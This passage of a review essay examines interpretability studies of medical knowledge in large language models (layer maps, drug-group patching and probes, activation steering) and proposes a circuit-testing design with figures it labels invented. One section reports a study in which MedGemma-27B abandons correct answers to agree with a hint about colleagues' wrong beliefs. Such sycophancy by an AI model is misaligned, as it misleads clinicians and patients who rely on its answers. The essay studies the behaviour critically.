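The 100 questions vary in content, unlike prompts from a single template, but they share one instruction, one layout and a choice of two answers. Wang reports no faithfulness score, so it isn't clear how much of the model's performance even the 100-edge circuits would preserve.

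### Layer maps of symptoms, diseases and drugs

The broadest survey is by Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*. They mapped knowledge about patients' ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses in five models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, and they used four methods:

- They projected each layer's activations into fewer dimensions and measured how well related prompts clustered together.
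- They computed how sensitive the model's loss was to the weights in each layer.
- They removed one layer at a time and had another language model, GPT-4o, grade how much the answers deteriorated.
- They patched the attention heads and MLP block of each layer.

The table gives their results for Llama3.3-70B, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 79. The last column shows the layer where a single measure reached its best value. For symptoms, diseases and drugs, this is the layer with the clearest clusters. For age, it is the layer where a straight line best fits the ages, and for doses, it is the layer with the largest patching effect.

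| Knowledge | Layers on the map | Layer with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 | 3 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 | 63 |
| Diseases | 0–5 or 27–37 | 58 |
| Drugs | 15–45 | 75 (by mechanism), 78 (by specialty) |
| Doses | 0–40, inconclusive | 79 |

Marinescu and colleagues conclude that this model processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. The clusters for symptoms, diseases and drugs are clearest in the second half, which is compatible with that conclusion because the map marks the layers where the clusters sharpen fastest, not where they are sharpest. However, a developer who wanted to edit the model's knowledge of diseases would choose different layers depending on which of the two columns they used. In GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, most of the analyses pointed to the second half, so the conclusion doesn't hold for those models.

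The rule for drawing the map makes knowledge look localized. For three of the four methods, the researchers marked layers whose values were above the 75th percentile. About a quarter of the layers exceed that threshold in any model, even one where knowledge is spread evenly and layers differ only by noise. Llama3.3-70B tolerated the removal of single layers well, but the map still marks the layers whose removal did the most harm, even if that harm was small.

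The patching scores for doses hardly distinguish the layers. The average over all layers was 2.20, and the best layer reached 2.64. A score of 1 means patching fully restored the clean answer. Scores this far above 1 probably come from prompts with a very small gap between the clean and corrupted scores.

The four methods also used different prompts. For age, the clustering used "He is 20 years old", and the sensitivity analysis used a question about when someone legally becomes an adult. The removal test used a question about how long people live around the world, and the patching compared a 75-year-old and a 5-year-old with memory problems. If the methods' results disagree, the cause may be the methods or the prompts. Running all four methods on every prompt would separate these two causes and show how much the map depends on wording.

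Some of these questions are hardly medical. In layer 37, the model's representation of age changed sharply between 17 and 18, which fits the legal age of adulthood better than any change in the body. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the later layers probably store other types of knowledge, but they did not map any. Testing the model on history or law might produce the same map, because removing an early layer can disrupt the later layers whatever the subject.

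Even a reliable map of this kind would only show researchers where to start looking for a circuit. The 31 layers on the map for drugs contain 1,984 attention heads and about 889,000 MLP neurons. The map doesn't show which of them matter, what information passes between them, or whether two questions about drugs use the same ones.

Marinescu and colleagues also say that a more directly relevant study, by He and colleagues, found circuits in the medical model MedLlama-8B that detect a patient's symptoms whether the model is diagnosing, recommending a treatment or summarizing. Using the same circuits across medical tasks is the second of the four things a domain claim needs. Showing that the circuits are specific to medicine would also require checking that they stay inactive, or at least don't affect the output, when a mechanic lists the symptoms of a faulty engine.

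### Drug groups across layers and tokens

*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower survey that examines one relation in more detail. The models had to choose which of two compounds belongs to a drug group. In one prompt, the group is "vasoconstrictor agents" and the right answer is ergotamine. The corrupted prompt changes only the group, to "bronchoconstrictor agents", which makes the other compound right. Because the options stay in place, this contrast tests knowledge of drugs better than reordering the options would. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 90% of the questions correctly, and OpenBioLLM-8B, a version trained on biomedical text, answered 92% correctly.

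In both models, patching the residual stream at the words for the drug group changed the answer when done in the first ten of 32 layers. Patching single MLP blocks had little effect, so the researchers patched windows of about ten blocks at once. Early-layer windows at the words for the group had an average maximum effect of 0.76, where 1 would fully restore the clean answer. At the final token of the prompt, the average maximum effect was 0.80.

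A ten-block window covers almost a third of the model's MLP blocks. We would expect this large joint effect and these small individual effects if many blocks each contributed weakly, although part of the joint effect may come from using windows, as in Zhang and Nanda's experiments. Either way, a circuit limited to blocks with strong individual effects could miss most of this knowledge.

Khwaja and colleagues also found that the strongest effects came from tokens in the middle of the group's name, whereas Meng and colleagues found them at the last token of a subject. Khwaja and colleagues suggest that models may form drug groups through a different mechanism from other facts. A simpler explanation is that "vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents" both end in "agents", so the last token is identical in the two prompts and patching it in the first layers changes almost nothing.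 Meng and colleagues instead corrupted every token of the subject with noise, including the last. Repeating the experiment with pairs of groups whose names end in different words would test this explanation.

Khwaja and colleagues studied how the knowledge spreads over tokens by training probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations. One probe had to distinguish "adrenergic alpha-agonists" from "adrenergic alpha-antagonists", two groups with opposite effects, and another had to distinguish stimulants from depressants of the central nervous system. Probes on single tokens did little better than chance, but probes on the sum of all the tokens in a name were almost perfect, even on the token vectors before the first layer. They conclude that the meaning of a drug group is distributed across tokens and already present at the model's input.

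But before the first layer, a token's vector only identifies the token. The sum of the vectors therefore encodes which tokens the name contains, which is enough to distinguish "agonists" from "antagonists" without any knowledge of pharmacology. The probe does badly on single tokens because the two names share most of them. A stricter test would train the probe on some of the drugs in each group and test it on other drugs whose names don't indicate what they do.

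The patching results are stronger evidence than the probing results, and they are consistent across two related models. However, they cover only one relation in a two-choice format, with no non-medical comparison, and the researchers state that they did not identify the attention heads or circuits involved. Other kinds of medical information may be organized differently. According to Khwaja and colleagues, a 2025 study by Ahsan and colleagues found that information about a patient's gender was concentrated in a model's middle MLP layers, while information about race was more spread out.

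### A bias that survives the removal of its features

The studies so far leave open whether a small set of features could control a model's medical answers. In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) tested this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They gave MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, with and without a sentence claiming that most colleagues believed a particular wrong answer. In 135 cases (10.6%), the model answered correctly without the hint but chose the suggested wrong answer with it.

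The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the features that the hint changed most, which were in layers 27 and 28. Removing those features restored no right answers. For a broader intervention, they averaged the difference between the activations with and without the hint and subtracted a multiple of it from all the activations in one layer. In layer 29, this corrected 21.9% of the biased answers, and the model kept 91.2% of its right answers on questions without a hint. Using separate averages for two groups of prompts raised the first figure to 29.2% but lowered the second to 73%.

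Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz conclude that the bias is highly distributed and that other features take over when they remove some. Removing the few top features failed to eliminate the bias, which is good evidence that those features alone don't control it. It is weaker evidence that other features took over, because the autoencoders may have missed part of what the hint changed, and the remaining features may already have carried enough of the bias to sustain it. Removing the top 10, 100 and 1,000 features in turn would show how many must be removed to eliminate the bias.

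The researchers also argue that the bias points in a similar direction from layer 26 to layer 35, while the 100 features most involved in it change quickly, with an overlap of only 0.33 between layers 26 and 27. But autoencoders for different layers normally have separate dictionaries, so feature 500 in one layer may be unrelated to feature 500 in the next. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched features between layers, and without matching them, a low overlap doesn't show that the model changed its representation.

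The mechanism may not be specific to medicine either. Telling a model that most colleagues believe something could sway it just as easily on a question about contract law. The study covers one of the seven biases in its dataset, one model and one answer format. Within those limits, it gives reason to doubt that removing a handful of features will correct a medical model, and the drop to 73% shows that a stronger intervention can damage the knowledge it was meant to protect.

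### How to test one medical circuit

None of these studies finds a circuit on some medical questions and then tests it, unchanged, on others. Current methods make this test feasible on an open model of about eight billion parameters. A team could write prompts for five types of question: diagnosis, drug groups, anatomy, drug interactions and laboratory values. Putting each type into four formats, with 25 wordings per format and 20 facts per wording, would give 10,000 prompts from 500 templates. The team would search for a circuit on part of this grid and keep the rest for testing.

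| | Sentence completion, multiple choice | Direct question, clinical note |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis, drug groups, anatomy** | Search | Test new formats |
| **Drug interactions, laboratory values** | Test new question types | Test both at once |

The team also holds back a few wordings and facts within the search cell. If the circuit fails only in the right-hand column, it depends on the format, and if it fails only in the bottom row, it covers some medical tasks but not others. Mixing all the prompts in a single test set would hide this difference.

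The corrupted prompts should change a medical detail, such as wheezing to heartburn, and keep any answer options in the same order. A second set should replace the patient with a faulty car, so that components that respond to the medical setting can also be scored. The circuit should consist of attention heads and single MLP neurons, or of features, but not of whole MLP blocks.

After fixing the circuit, the team measures its faithfulness in each cell and compares it with the faithfulness of a circuit found in that cell.

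Car repair is also a useful control for specificity. The prompt "The engine makes a knocking sound, so the fault is" has the same form as a diagnosis and requires a similar inference from signs to causes, but no medical knowledge. The team would write car repair questions in all four formats, add another subject such as law, and ablate the medical circuit on both subjects. It would also find a circuit for each control subject and ablate it on the medical prompts, to check whether medical answers are easier to disrupt in general.

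Finally, the team repeats all the measurements at several circuit sizes. The figures below are invented. Accuracy losses are measured after ablating the circuit, and the medical losses come from the cell where both the question type and the format are new.

| Neurons in the circuit | Faithfulness, search cell | Faithfulness, both new | Accuracy lost, medicine | Accuracy lost, car repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
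| 200 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 18 points | 9 points |
| 20,000 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 52 points | 47 points |

The 2,000-neuron circuit has a faithfulness of 0.90 in the search cell but fails on most new medical questions, so a team that measured only the search cell would wrongly report it as a medical circuit. The 20,000-neuron circuit handles the new questions, but its neurons matter almost as much for car repair. No size gives both coverage and specificity, so these figures would suggest narrow circuits for particular questions on top of general machinery for finding causes.

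The claim would hold up if, say, 2,000 neurons reached 0.80 on the new questions and ablating them lowered scores by 40 points on medicine but only 5 on car repair. The team should choose such thresholds before looking at the test cells, compute margins of error by resampling whole templates, and repeat the test with a second scoring method and a second kind of ablation.
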